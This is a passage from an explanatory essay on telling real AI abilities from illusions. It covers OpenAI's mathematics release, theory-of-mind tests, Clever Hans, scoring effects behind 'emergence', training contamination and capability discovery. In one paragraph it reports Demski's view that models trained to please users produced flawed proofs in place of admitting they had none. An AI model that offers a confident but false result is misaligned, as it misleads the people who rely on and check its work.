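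The October release was better documented. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* says the company published statistics on the number of attempted problems along with the papers, and The Express Tribune and TechSpot both report the company's figure as about 4,000. The release contained 722 manuscripts in 372 groups, because one result may come with supporting arguments or alternative proofs. We can calculate several success rates from the breakdown by Leech and colleagues.

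| What counts as a success | Number | Share of 4,000 problems |
|---|---|---|
| Any published result | 372 | 9.3% |
| A full solution | about 234 | 5.9% |
| A result with a complete Lean proof at release | about 156 | 3.9% |

Within four days of the release, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others. Leech and colleagues, who wrote at that point, consider this normal in research mathematics. Only 78 of the 372 results were counterexamples. Most of the others proved or disproved a general statement, so Gowers's reason for relief in May applies to about a fifth of the results.

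A 9% success rate doesn't make any of the proofs less valid, and random guessing won't produce a long proof that Lean accepts, even in 4,000 attempts. The rate is also high by human standards. Everyone who had tried these open problems had failed to settle them, and a mathematician who could solve one in eleven after a few hours' thought would be extraordinary.

But the low success rate means that the same model will probably fail on another problem of the same kind. It also increases the computing power used per published result. OpenAI says the average result took the equivalent of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking. If each failure took as long, the company used the equivalent of about 32 hours for every result it published.

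Knowing the number of attempts also lets us compare systems. Suppose one system solves 9% of such problems and another solves 1%. Either can produce ten good results, the first after about 110 attempts and the second after about 1,000, so we can't tell from ten successes alone which system produced them. In 4,000 attempts, we would expect about 360 successes from the first and 40 from the second, so a total of 372 would clearly have come from the first.

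The figure doesn't show how OpenAI chose the problems or what the solved ones had in common. If most of the 372 needed only a known method that nobody had tried on them, the release is excellent evidence of wide reading and persistence, but weaker evidence of originality. Scientific American expected mathematicians to need months to work out how many of the proofs contain important new ideas and how many mostly combine existing techniques.

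### Inventing concepts

Some sceptics would be more impressed by a new concept that mathematicians adopted than by another proof. Someone who gives a system a theorem to prove has already decided what is worth knowing and can tell when the system has finished. Nobody states in advance what a good new concept would be. For example, mathematicians had to think of the concept of a group (a collection of operations, such as the rotations of a cube) before anyone could prove theorems about groups.

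Benson-Tilsen and Abram Demski, who also works on AI risk, discussed the underlying issue in *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, a dialogue that predates the 2026 results. Benson-Tilsen distinguishes ideas that a mind originates from ideas that it copies. An originated idea doesn't have to be new to the world. He says children mostly work out for themselves what a chair is and then attach the word to it. He thinks language models don't gain ideas in this way, and that when we ask whether general intelligence is near, we are really asking about the ability to originate ideas.

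Demski agreed that the models of the time did badly at novel tasks. He could have a long and accurate conversation with one about category theory, but it made basic mistakes when he asked it to apply the ideas in an unfamiliar way. If he asked it to prove a new theorem, the proof usually contained a hidden step that assumed the conclusion. But Demski suspected that these flawed proofs came mainly from training models to satisfy the user, which led them to produce a bad proof instead of saying they had none. He didn't think the flawed proofs showed a permanent limit.

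Demski also argued that a system could achieve a lot without the creativity Benson-Tilsen had in mind. He took up another participant's idea of the deductive closure of human knowledge, everything that follows from combining what people already know. He added an inductive closure, which also includes the patterns a system could infer from existing examples. Either would go well beyond what any single expert could work out.

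Recent results support Demski's position on proofs. Models now prove new theorems that Lean accepts, and the unit distance result looks very much like part of the deductive closure, since it followed from number theory already in the literature. Benson-Tilsen could accept this, because combining known ideas is different from originating them. But Shankar's praise for the model's original ideas suggests that even experts who have read the same proof may disagree about whether its ideas are original or combinations of known ones.

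The distinction is also hard to test. If a child who has never studied mathematics rediscovers prime numbers, we can be confident that the child originated the idea. A language model's training text probably covered every concept in the textbooks, so the model could show the same ability only by producing a concept that was new to everyone. Even then, someone might find a forgotten paper containing something similar. Wood points out that when a person doesn't mention earlier work, mathematicians assume that the person didn't know about it, but they can't assume this about a model.

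Adoption takes time as well. In the interview with Patel, Tao says that many great ideas had a poor reception at first, and that their value depended on what other people later did with them. His example is the base-ten number system, which is useful largely because everyone uses it. He doubts that anyone can grade an idea in isolation, or train a system to have fruitful ideas the way developers train it to solve problems with checkable answers. If he is right, it is harder to train a system to produce good concepts than to produce proofs, so success with concepts would be better evidence of general ability. But concepts are also a slow and unreliable test, because mathematicians might ignore a good one from a machine, or adopt a mediocre one because a famous company promoted it.

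Some concepts will probably turn out to be easy for machines, as some famous theorems did. Gowers expects AI to soon be very good at building theories, formulating definitions and asking interesting questions. A sceptic who uses concepts as the standard should therefore say beforehand what kind would count, such as a definition that mathematicians in several fields still use five years after a machine proposed it.

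## How to tell a real unexpected ability from an illusion

Mathematicians can check a proof without knowing how a machine found it, but most unexpected abilities can't be confirmed from the output alone. A language model that correctly answers a question about what a character in a story believes may be able to work out people's beliefs in general, or it may only have recognised a familiar kind of story. Researchers who study animals and young children have faced this problem for over a century, most famously with a horse called Clever Hans.

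### The horse that seemed to count

Clever Hans was a horse in Germany in the early 1900s who answered questions by tapping a hoof. He appeared to do arithmetic, read a clock and identify the composer of a piece of music. Some people suspected a hoax, but Hans could answer even when his trainer was absent, and in 1904 an official inquiry concluded that his abilities were genuine.

Mitchell tells the rest of the story in *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst found that Hans failed if the questioner didn't know the answer, or if Hans couldn't see the questioner's face. Questioners changed their expression slightly when Hans reached the right number of taps, and he was watching for that change. They didn't know they were doing it, and Pfungst couldn't stop himself even when he tried.

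Suppose one horse can count and another only reads the questioner's face. When the questioner knows the answer, both horses are right nine times in ten. A correct answer then has a likelihood ratio of 1, so even a thousand of them wouldn't help us work out which horse we have. When the questioner doesn't know the answer, the counting horse is still right nine times in ten, but the face-reader is right perhaps one time in ten. The ratio is then 9, so a few questions are enough to tell which horse we have.

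A text-only chatbot can't see the user's face, but users also give cues in writing. In *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn, 2026), the researchers told Anthropic's Claude about Jake, who fills a shoe box with toys, closes it, labels it "nike shoes" and then reads the label. With its step-by-step reasoning switched off, Claude answered that Jake believes the box contains shoes. When the researchers asked "Why?", Claude changed its answer to toys.

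They gave the model half marks because they thought it had the ability but didn't use it reliably. But "Why?" may instead have acted as a hint that the answer was wrong. We could test this by counting how often "Why?" makes the model give up a correct answer. Ordinary users rarely do this because they tend to query answers that look wrong, and they may then credit the model with working out the correction by itself.

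### Stories about what people believe

Theory of mind is the ability to work out what other people believe, want or intend. Psychologists often test it in children with stories about someone who has a false belief. Kosinski (2023), in *Theory of Mind May Have Spontaneously Emerged in Large Language Models*, gave such stories to several models. In one, Sam finds a bag full of popcorn with a label that says "chocolate". She can't see inside, and she reads the label. When completing a sentence about what Sam believes is in the bag, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 gave "chocolate" a probability of 99%. It also correctly identified the actual contents as popcorn.

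Research assistants who didn't know the hypothesis wrote 40 new stories, so that the models couldn't have memorised them. To solve a story, a model had to correctly answer three questions about it and three about a version with the key details swapped. GPT-3.5 solved 93% of the stories, about the level of nine-year-old children, while the earliest models solved almost none. Kosinski also shuffled the words of the stories to check whether word frequencies alone produced the right answers. GPT-3.5 usually failed on the shuffled versions. He suggested that theory of mind had emerged as a by-product of better language skills, much as Nolfi's account of indirectly acquired abilities would predict.

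In *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, published later that month, Ullman (2023) made small changes to two of the stories. GPT-3.5 still gave a 95% probability that Sam believed the bag contained chocolate when the bag was transparent, 98% when she couldn't read, and 87% even when she had filled it with popcorn and written the label herself. In the other story, Mark moves a cat from a basket to a box while John is out. When Ullman asked where Mark thinks the cat is, GPT-3.5 gave a 99% probability that he thinks it is in the basket.

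Ullman at first reported one more error, but later found that it depended on an accidental double space before a sentence.

Ullman argues that a few failures like these should outweigh many successes. If a machine answers 100 questions such as 3 × 7 correctly and then fails completely on 213 × 261, it has probably memorised the small products, and we shouldn't conclude that it is 99% of the way to knowing how to multiply. This is a good argument when the real ability would prevent such failures. But Ullman chose the changes to expose errors, and did not report how often a typical change would cause one. He was reluctant to publish a systematic set of changes because developers could train models on it.

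Kosinski's revised study, *Evaluating large language models in theory of mind tasks* (2024), dealt with much of the criticism. Each of its 40 tasks combined a false-belief story with three closely matched stories in which the character's belief is true. To solve a task, a model had to get all four stories right, plus a reversed version of each. The version of GPT-3.5 that had solved 93% of the tasks in the 2023 test solved 20% of these. GPT-4 solved 75%, about the level of six-year-olds. So the original claim about GPT-3.5 was far too strong, but GPT-4 did quite well on a much harder test.

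### What later tests found

Controls can also show that a failure is misleading. *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans* compared models with 1,907 people on several tests, including one about social blunders, such as a guest calling some curtains ugly without knowing that the host made them. Meta's LLaMA2 beat people on this test, whereas GPT-4 did poorly. Follow-up experiments suggested that LLaMA2 was simply biased towards answering that the speaker didn't know, which was the right answer on this test. GPT-4 could make the inference but was too cautious to commit to an answer.

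De Haan and colleagues wrote 14 new stories based on Ullman's changes and tried them on newer models, most of which reason at length before they answer. Claude scored 10 out of 14 with reasoning on and 7 with it off. But none of the models fully solved the stories in which someone moves an object between see-through containers, or from the top of one piece of furniture to another. In one of these, Claude called the story a classic false-belief task and gave the standard answer, although the character would have seen the object on walking in. The researchers suspect that people find these stories easy because they picture the scene. There were only two stories of each kind, so this is no more than a plausible guess.

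They also reproduce other researchers' results on a larger test, which has separate questions about characters with false beliefs and characters with true beliefs.

| Model | Correct when the belief is false | Correct when the belief is true |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 38.5% | 80.5% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 77.0% | 59.5% |
| o1-preview | 100% | 36% |
| o3-mini (high effort) | 99.5% | 28.5% |

The other column suggests that o1-preview often reported false beliefs where there were none. Someone who used only the traditional false-belief questions would miss this and think that the model had mastered the task.

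Another approach is to have models use the ability instead of answering questions about it. In *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (Sohail, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), people and models played games against computer opponents that adapt to the other player. GPT-5 did about as well as people in a game where an employee decides whether to work or shirk while an employer decides whether to inspect. It did better than people in a version of rock-paper-scissors, and it adjusted its strategy to how sophisticated the opponent was. The researchers had replaced the names of the moves with meaningless letters because models have habits in the ordinary game.

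These results are hard to explain as memory of old psychology stories. But a higher score in a game doesn't always come from the ability the game is supposed to measure. When the researchers told Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash to predict the employer's choice before each move, its average payoff rose from 14.2 to 22.4, even though its predictions were worse than chance.

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey from October, concludes that the leading models match people on many theory-of-mind tests but that small changes to the format still cause errors. A model may also correctly predict what someone believes without acting on that prediction. These findings suggest much more ability than Ullman found in 2023, though they are more mixed than Kosinski's.

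### Abilities that appear suddenly

An ability may also seem more surprising than it is because of how researchers score the test. The word "emergent" causes some confusion here because it has two senses, as CSET's *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* explains. In the broad sense, every ability of a neural network is emergent, since engineers design only its simple structure and its training method. In the narrow sense, an ability is emergent if it appears suddenly and unpredictably as models grow.

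Jason Wei and colleagues popularised the narrow sense of "emergent" in a 2022 paper, which used the word for abilities that larger models had and smaller ones didn't. TechTalks' *AI scientists are studying the “emergent” abilities of large language models* (2022) quotes their conclusion that even larger models would probably gain more abilities, and that probably nobody knew everything existing models could do.

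In 2023 Rylan Schaeffer and two Stanford colleagues replied that the suddenness was often a mirage. Nautilus' *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?* illustrates their argument with three-digit addition. If an answer counts only when every digit is right, a model that gets most digits right scores the same as one that gets none. This scoring hides steady improvement until the model is nearly perfect.

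As with the ten-part freelance projects, a model that gets each of ten steps right independently with probability p has a p¹⁰ chance of getting the whole answer right.

| Accuracy per step | Score with credit for each step | Score if all ten steps must be right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 50% | 0.1% |
| 0.80 | 80% | 11% |
| 0.90 | 90% | 35% |
| 0.95 | 95% | 60% |
| 0.99 | 99% | 90% |

Between 0.80 and 0.99, the middle column rises by less than a quarter of its starting value, while the right-hand column rises more than eightfold. A small test makes early progress even harder to see. At 0.60 per step, a model has a 0.6% chance of getting a whole answer right, so it will probably score zero on 100 questions. Researchers who look only at that score will think the model can't do the task.

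The strict scoring in Kosinski's revised study could have had this effect. If the eight parts of each task were independent, GPT-3.5's 20% would correspond to getting about 82% of the parts right, and GPT-4's 75% to about 96%. A large gap between the two models may therefore reflect a fairly small difference in accuracy. (The parts are probably not independent, so these figures are only rough.)

De Haan and colleagues point to a similar pattern in tests from 2025. On a benchmark that marks each question separately, GPT-4o scored 98.0% and o1-preview 98.3%. On another, which gives credit only if a model correctly answers a whole set of questions about a conversation, they scored 11.1% and 44.4%. The second benchmark also differs in content, so the scoring rule can't explain all of the wider gap between the models, but de Haan and colleagues think the rule made the less consistent models look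 worse.

Schaeffer's argument is about how suddenly an ability appears, and doesn't deny that the ability is real. A model that gets 90% of ten-step answers right can do the task, and the Stanford group accepted that large models can do things that smaller ones can't, including some that nobody trained them to do. The argument mainly makes the jump less surprising, because someone who had tracked accuracy per step and seen the error rate halve with each new model could have predicted it.

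Some sudden gains may still be unpredictable. Accuracy per step may itself jump, and researchers often find the measure that makes progress look smooth only after they know the result. A threshold can also matter a great deal in practice. If a program has to complete ten steps to pay a bill, nine correct steps don't help a customer whose money goes to the wrong account. Raising the success rate for the whole task from 11% to 90% makes the program useful, even if each step improved gradually. Strict scoring is also justified in Kosinski's revised study, because a model that always assumed a false belief would get a quarter of the parts right and shouldn't get credit for that.

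### "Nobody trained it for this"

To show that a model has an ability it wasn't trained for, you need to know what was in its training, and outsiders usually can't see that. Kosinski wrote in 2023 that he saw no indication anyone had deliberately engineered theory of mind into the models. But OpenAI hadn't even published the size of some of them, and he had to rely on someone else's estimates, so the lack of any indication was weak evidence about how they were trained.

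*Do large language models have a theory of mind?* (Pang, Pang and colleagues, 2025), a reply to the revised study, suggests that developers probably trained or engineered the newer models for these tasks, since performance rose so suddenly. This is a weak inference, because strict scoring can make gradual progress look sudden. But Pang and colleagues also propose ways to test this. A model specially trained on false-belief stories should see false beliefs too often, for example when a container is transparent. The errors on true beliefs in the table above fit that prediction, but they don't show whether special training caused them.

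They also propose giving an older model extra training on material of this kind. If its scores rose sharply, the newer models' success could be due to their training data. That result would show that such data can produce the effect, but not that a particular company had used it.

Even a developer may not know whether a task appeared in a model's training data. The training text is too large for anyone to read, and searching it for particular words will miss paraphrases and translations. Later stages of training add more material. Mitchell notes in The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* (2026) that AI companies employ thousands of people to compare answers and give feedback, and some of them may well have asked about hidden objects or noisy tractors. Ullman apologised in a footnote for probably making later researchers' work harder by publishing his altered stories.

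A drop in scores on newer questions can reveal contamination, as when GPT-4 did much worse on programming problems published after its training data ended. But a model may do well on new questions because its developers trained it in that skill, as Anthropic apparently trained Claude to work with proteins.

Readers should therefore usually take "nobody trained it for this" to mean that nobody outside the company knows of any such training. As the earlier worked example showed, even a small chance of hidden training makes a success much weaker evidence. A company that wants more credit for a surprising success could let independent auditors search its data and see the list of tasks it used in training.

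### A map of the world from an untrained network

Some claims rest on patterns inside a model rather than on its answers. Researchers look for these patterns with a probe, a simple formula for predicting some fact from the network's internal activity. A 2023 paper that got a lot of attention on social media used probes to argue that language models had learned literal maps of the world. The probes could estimate a place's latitude and longitude from the activity its name produced.

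Altmeyer, Demetriou and colleagues (2024) show in *Position* that such a result may mean little. They fed a small, untrained neural network information about places, including very noisy versions of their coordinates, along with many random numbers. A probe could still recover a rough map of the world from the network's activity, because some of the information in the input had survived.

They also tested a language model that other researchers had trained to classify statements from the US Federal Reserve. Probes on the model's activity could predict inflation to some extent, which might suggest that it had learned some economics. They then wrote sentences about inflation and deflation in the number of birds, including a warning about "dovelation". The probe was apparently responding to the vocabulary, because it predicted higher inflation when bird numbers were rising and lower inflation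 when they were falling, though the effect was somewhat weaker than for sentences about prices.

Altmeyer and colleagues think that AI research encourages people to misread findings like these, because people see human qualities in things that aren't human, researchers look for evidence that supports what they already believe, and companies profit from dramatic claims. They want researchers to start from the hypothesis that a system lacks general intelligence, and to subject claims that it has it to severe tests "that go beyond the display of surprise". A severe test is one that a claim would probably fail if it were false.

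The complaint is partly fair, but the untrained network had coordinates in its input, so its map doesn't show that every map found in a trained model is meaningless. It would be better to use untrained networks as a control and measure how much more a probe can find after training. The Othello experiment described earlier is stronger evidence than a probe alone, because the researchers changed the model's internal representation of the board and its moves changed to match. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* describes probes that could separately read off a character's belief and the true state of affairs in two small models, which is only suggestive evidence by the same standard.

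Scepticism by default can also lead researchers to miss abilities a machine has. *Bringing Comparative Cognition To Computers* (2025) warns of both this error and the opposite one, crediting a machine with abilities it lacks. Researchers who demand severe tests for successes should be equally careful before they treat a failure as proof of inability.

### Controls from research on animals and infants

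Mitchell thinks AI researchers should learn from people who study animals and babies, since animals and babies can't explain how they reached an answer. Mitchell recommends that researchers watch for their own tendency to see human qualities in machines, test rival explanations, vary the task, examine how the system gets its answers, distinguish competence from performance, and study failures.

A long dispute about babies shows what it takes to test rival explanations. In 2007, researchers showed infants a puppet trying to climb a hill. One puppet pushed it up and another pushed it down. The infants mostly reached for the helper, which suggested that they prefer kind behaviour. In 2012, another group noticed that the climber bounced when it reached the top with help. When the group moved the bouncing to the scene with the unhelpful puppet, infants tended to choose that puppet. The original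 team's first author replied that differences in the new puppet show might have hidden the climber's goal. In 2024, a much larger study across 37 laboratories found no significant preference for the helper.

The evidence took 17 years to reach its present state, even though nobody involved had been careless and the original team had run several controls. Critics of a claim about a language model rarely get that long, because the claim may be out of date within months.

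Mitchell's research group studied how models solve ConceptARC, a set of grid puzzles similar to ARC but simpler, by asking OpenAI's o3 and two other models to state the rule they had found as well as produce the final grid. When a model's grid was right, its rule was the intended one only about 70% of the time, compared with about 90% for people. Some of the unintended rules used the numbers that stood for colours in the text version of the puzzle, which people looking at the coloured grid don't see. A model that relies on such a rule may fail if the numbers change.

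The same experiment also showed hidden competence. Models working from pictures sometimes stated the right rule but misjudged the size of the grid and gave the wrong answer. Psychologists see the same problem in babies, who may fail to search for a hidden toy because they can't coordinate the movements, even if they know it still exists. So a score can overestimate or underestimate an ability, and we need a second kind of evidence to tell which.

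A model might make up its stated rule after producing an answer. Mitchell's group found that the rules nearly always matched the grids the models produced, even when the grids were wrong. This is some reason to take the rules seriously, but it doesn't prove that the models used them.

### A proper test of the tractor

In the tractor example, the testers would first write down what would count as success, before anyone runs the test. Mechanics could prepare 100 written descriptions of faults whose causes they have confirmed. The developers, some mechanics and some ordinary users would each predict the model's score.

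*Emergent Language as an Approach to Conscious AI* (2026) gives a good example of a rule fixed in advance, in an experiment on small artificial agents that exchange signals. Before looking at the results from one control group, the researchers decided what would count as the same effect as in the main experiment. At least four of five training runs had to go in the expected direction, the average effect had to be at least half as large as in the main experiment, and one further comparison had to rule out a different cause. They also set a level below which they would report no evidence of the effect.

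Recorded predictions may still be poorly informed, and the cut-off points are somewhat arbitrary. Nobody can record a prediction about an ability they haven't thought of, and the debate began with abilities of that kind.

The examiners should also vary the descriptions. Some changes should leave the diagnosis the same, such as a different make of tractor or an irrelevant remark about the weather. Mitchell cites Apple researchers who found that models did worse on simple sums about picking kiwis when the question mentioned that some of the fruit were small. Other changes should alter the diagnosis, such as adding that the knocking stops when the engine warms up. A model that has matched the description to a forum post in its training data may still give the old answer.

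Researchers also have to test the altered questions on people, because a change may make a question harder or more ambiguous for everyone. In another of Mitchell's studies, with Martha Lewis, people did about as well on letter puzzles in a made-up alphabet as on ordinary ones, while the GPT models did substantially worse. The human results suggest that the new puzzles were not simply harder. Altered questions may not stay useful for long, since developers may train on them once they are public.

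Next, the examiners should count every failure and compare the model's score with what a simple shortcut would achieve. If 60 of the 100 tractors have a worn bearing, a program that always says "worn bearing" will score 60%. The Yale Review essay describes an image program that was highly accurate at spotting malignant skin lesions, partly because photographs of malignant lesions more often included a ruler. The person typing in the descriptions shouldn't know the diagnoses, and the judges shouldn't know which answers came from the model.

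A test needs many cases. A system that is right 90% of the time will get 20 cases in a row right about 12% of the time, so a perfect run of 20 doesn't show that it never fails. The cases also need to represent real use. If mechanics choose them, for example, they may pick faults that are easy to describe, and the model could still do badly with the vague messages that ordinary users write.

Finally, another group should repeat the test with its own tractors and questions. This is the best protection against an unnoticed cue or a lucky choice of cases, but it doesn't protect against a mistake that both groups share, such as drawing their faults from the same repair manual. Companies also update or withdraw models, so the second group may be unable to test the same one. If every repetition succeeds, the groups will have shown that the model can diagnose tractors, but it may still have been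 trained to do so.

### Using models to search for unlisted abilities

All these steps begin after someone has noticed a possible ability. Researchers can also search for abilities that nobody has thought of, instead of waiting for a user to come across them. In 2025 Cong Lu, Shengran Hu and Jeff Clune described a method for this called automated capability discovery.

One language model acts as the scientist and another, possibly a copy of the first, acts as the subject. The scientist invents a family of tasks, with instructions and a way to score the answers. The subject attempts them, and the scientist uses the results to propose a different family. A filter discards proposals too similar to earlier ones. Software then groups the tasks by topic so people can read a summary of what the subject did well and badly.

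The three researchers tried this on models from the GPT, Claude and Llama families. It produced thousands of distinct tasks across dozens of broader areas, and found both failures and successes. People who checked samples of the automatic scores mostly agreed with them.

This deals with part of the selection problem, because the program records every task it tried. It also searches much more widely than a small team could. But the search is limited to tasks the scientist model can generate, and that model was trained on much the same text as the subject. The search may therefore miss abilities that would surprise a mechanic. The method also can't establish whether the subject's training covered a task, so some of the unlisted abilities it finds may have been trained.

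Searching on this scale also produces false alarms. Suppose the program tries 5,000 tasks that the subject can't do, and each has a 1% chance of looking like a success through luck. About 50 will look like discoveries. If researchers retest those 50 on new questions, and the chance of a lucky pass is still 1%, there is a good chance that none will pass. Retesting is less likely to catch scoring errors, because a scientist model that wrongly accepts one answer will probably accept a similar one again. Someone who knows the field still has to check the most surprising results by hand, and for tasks that no expert has ever thought about, it may not be obvious who is qualified to do that.
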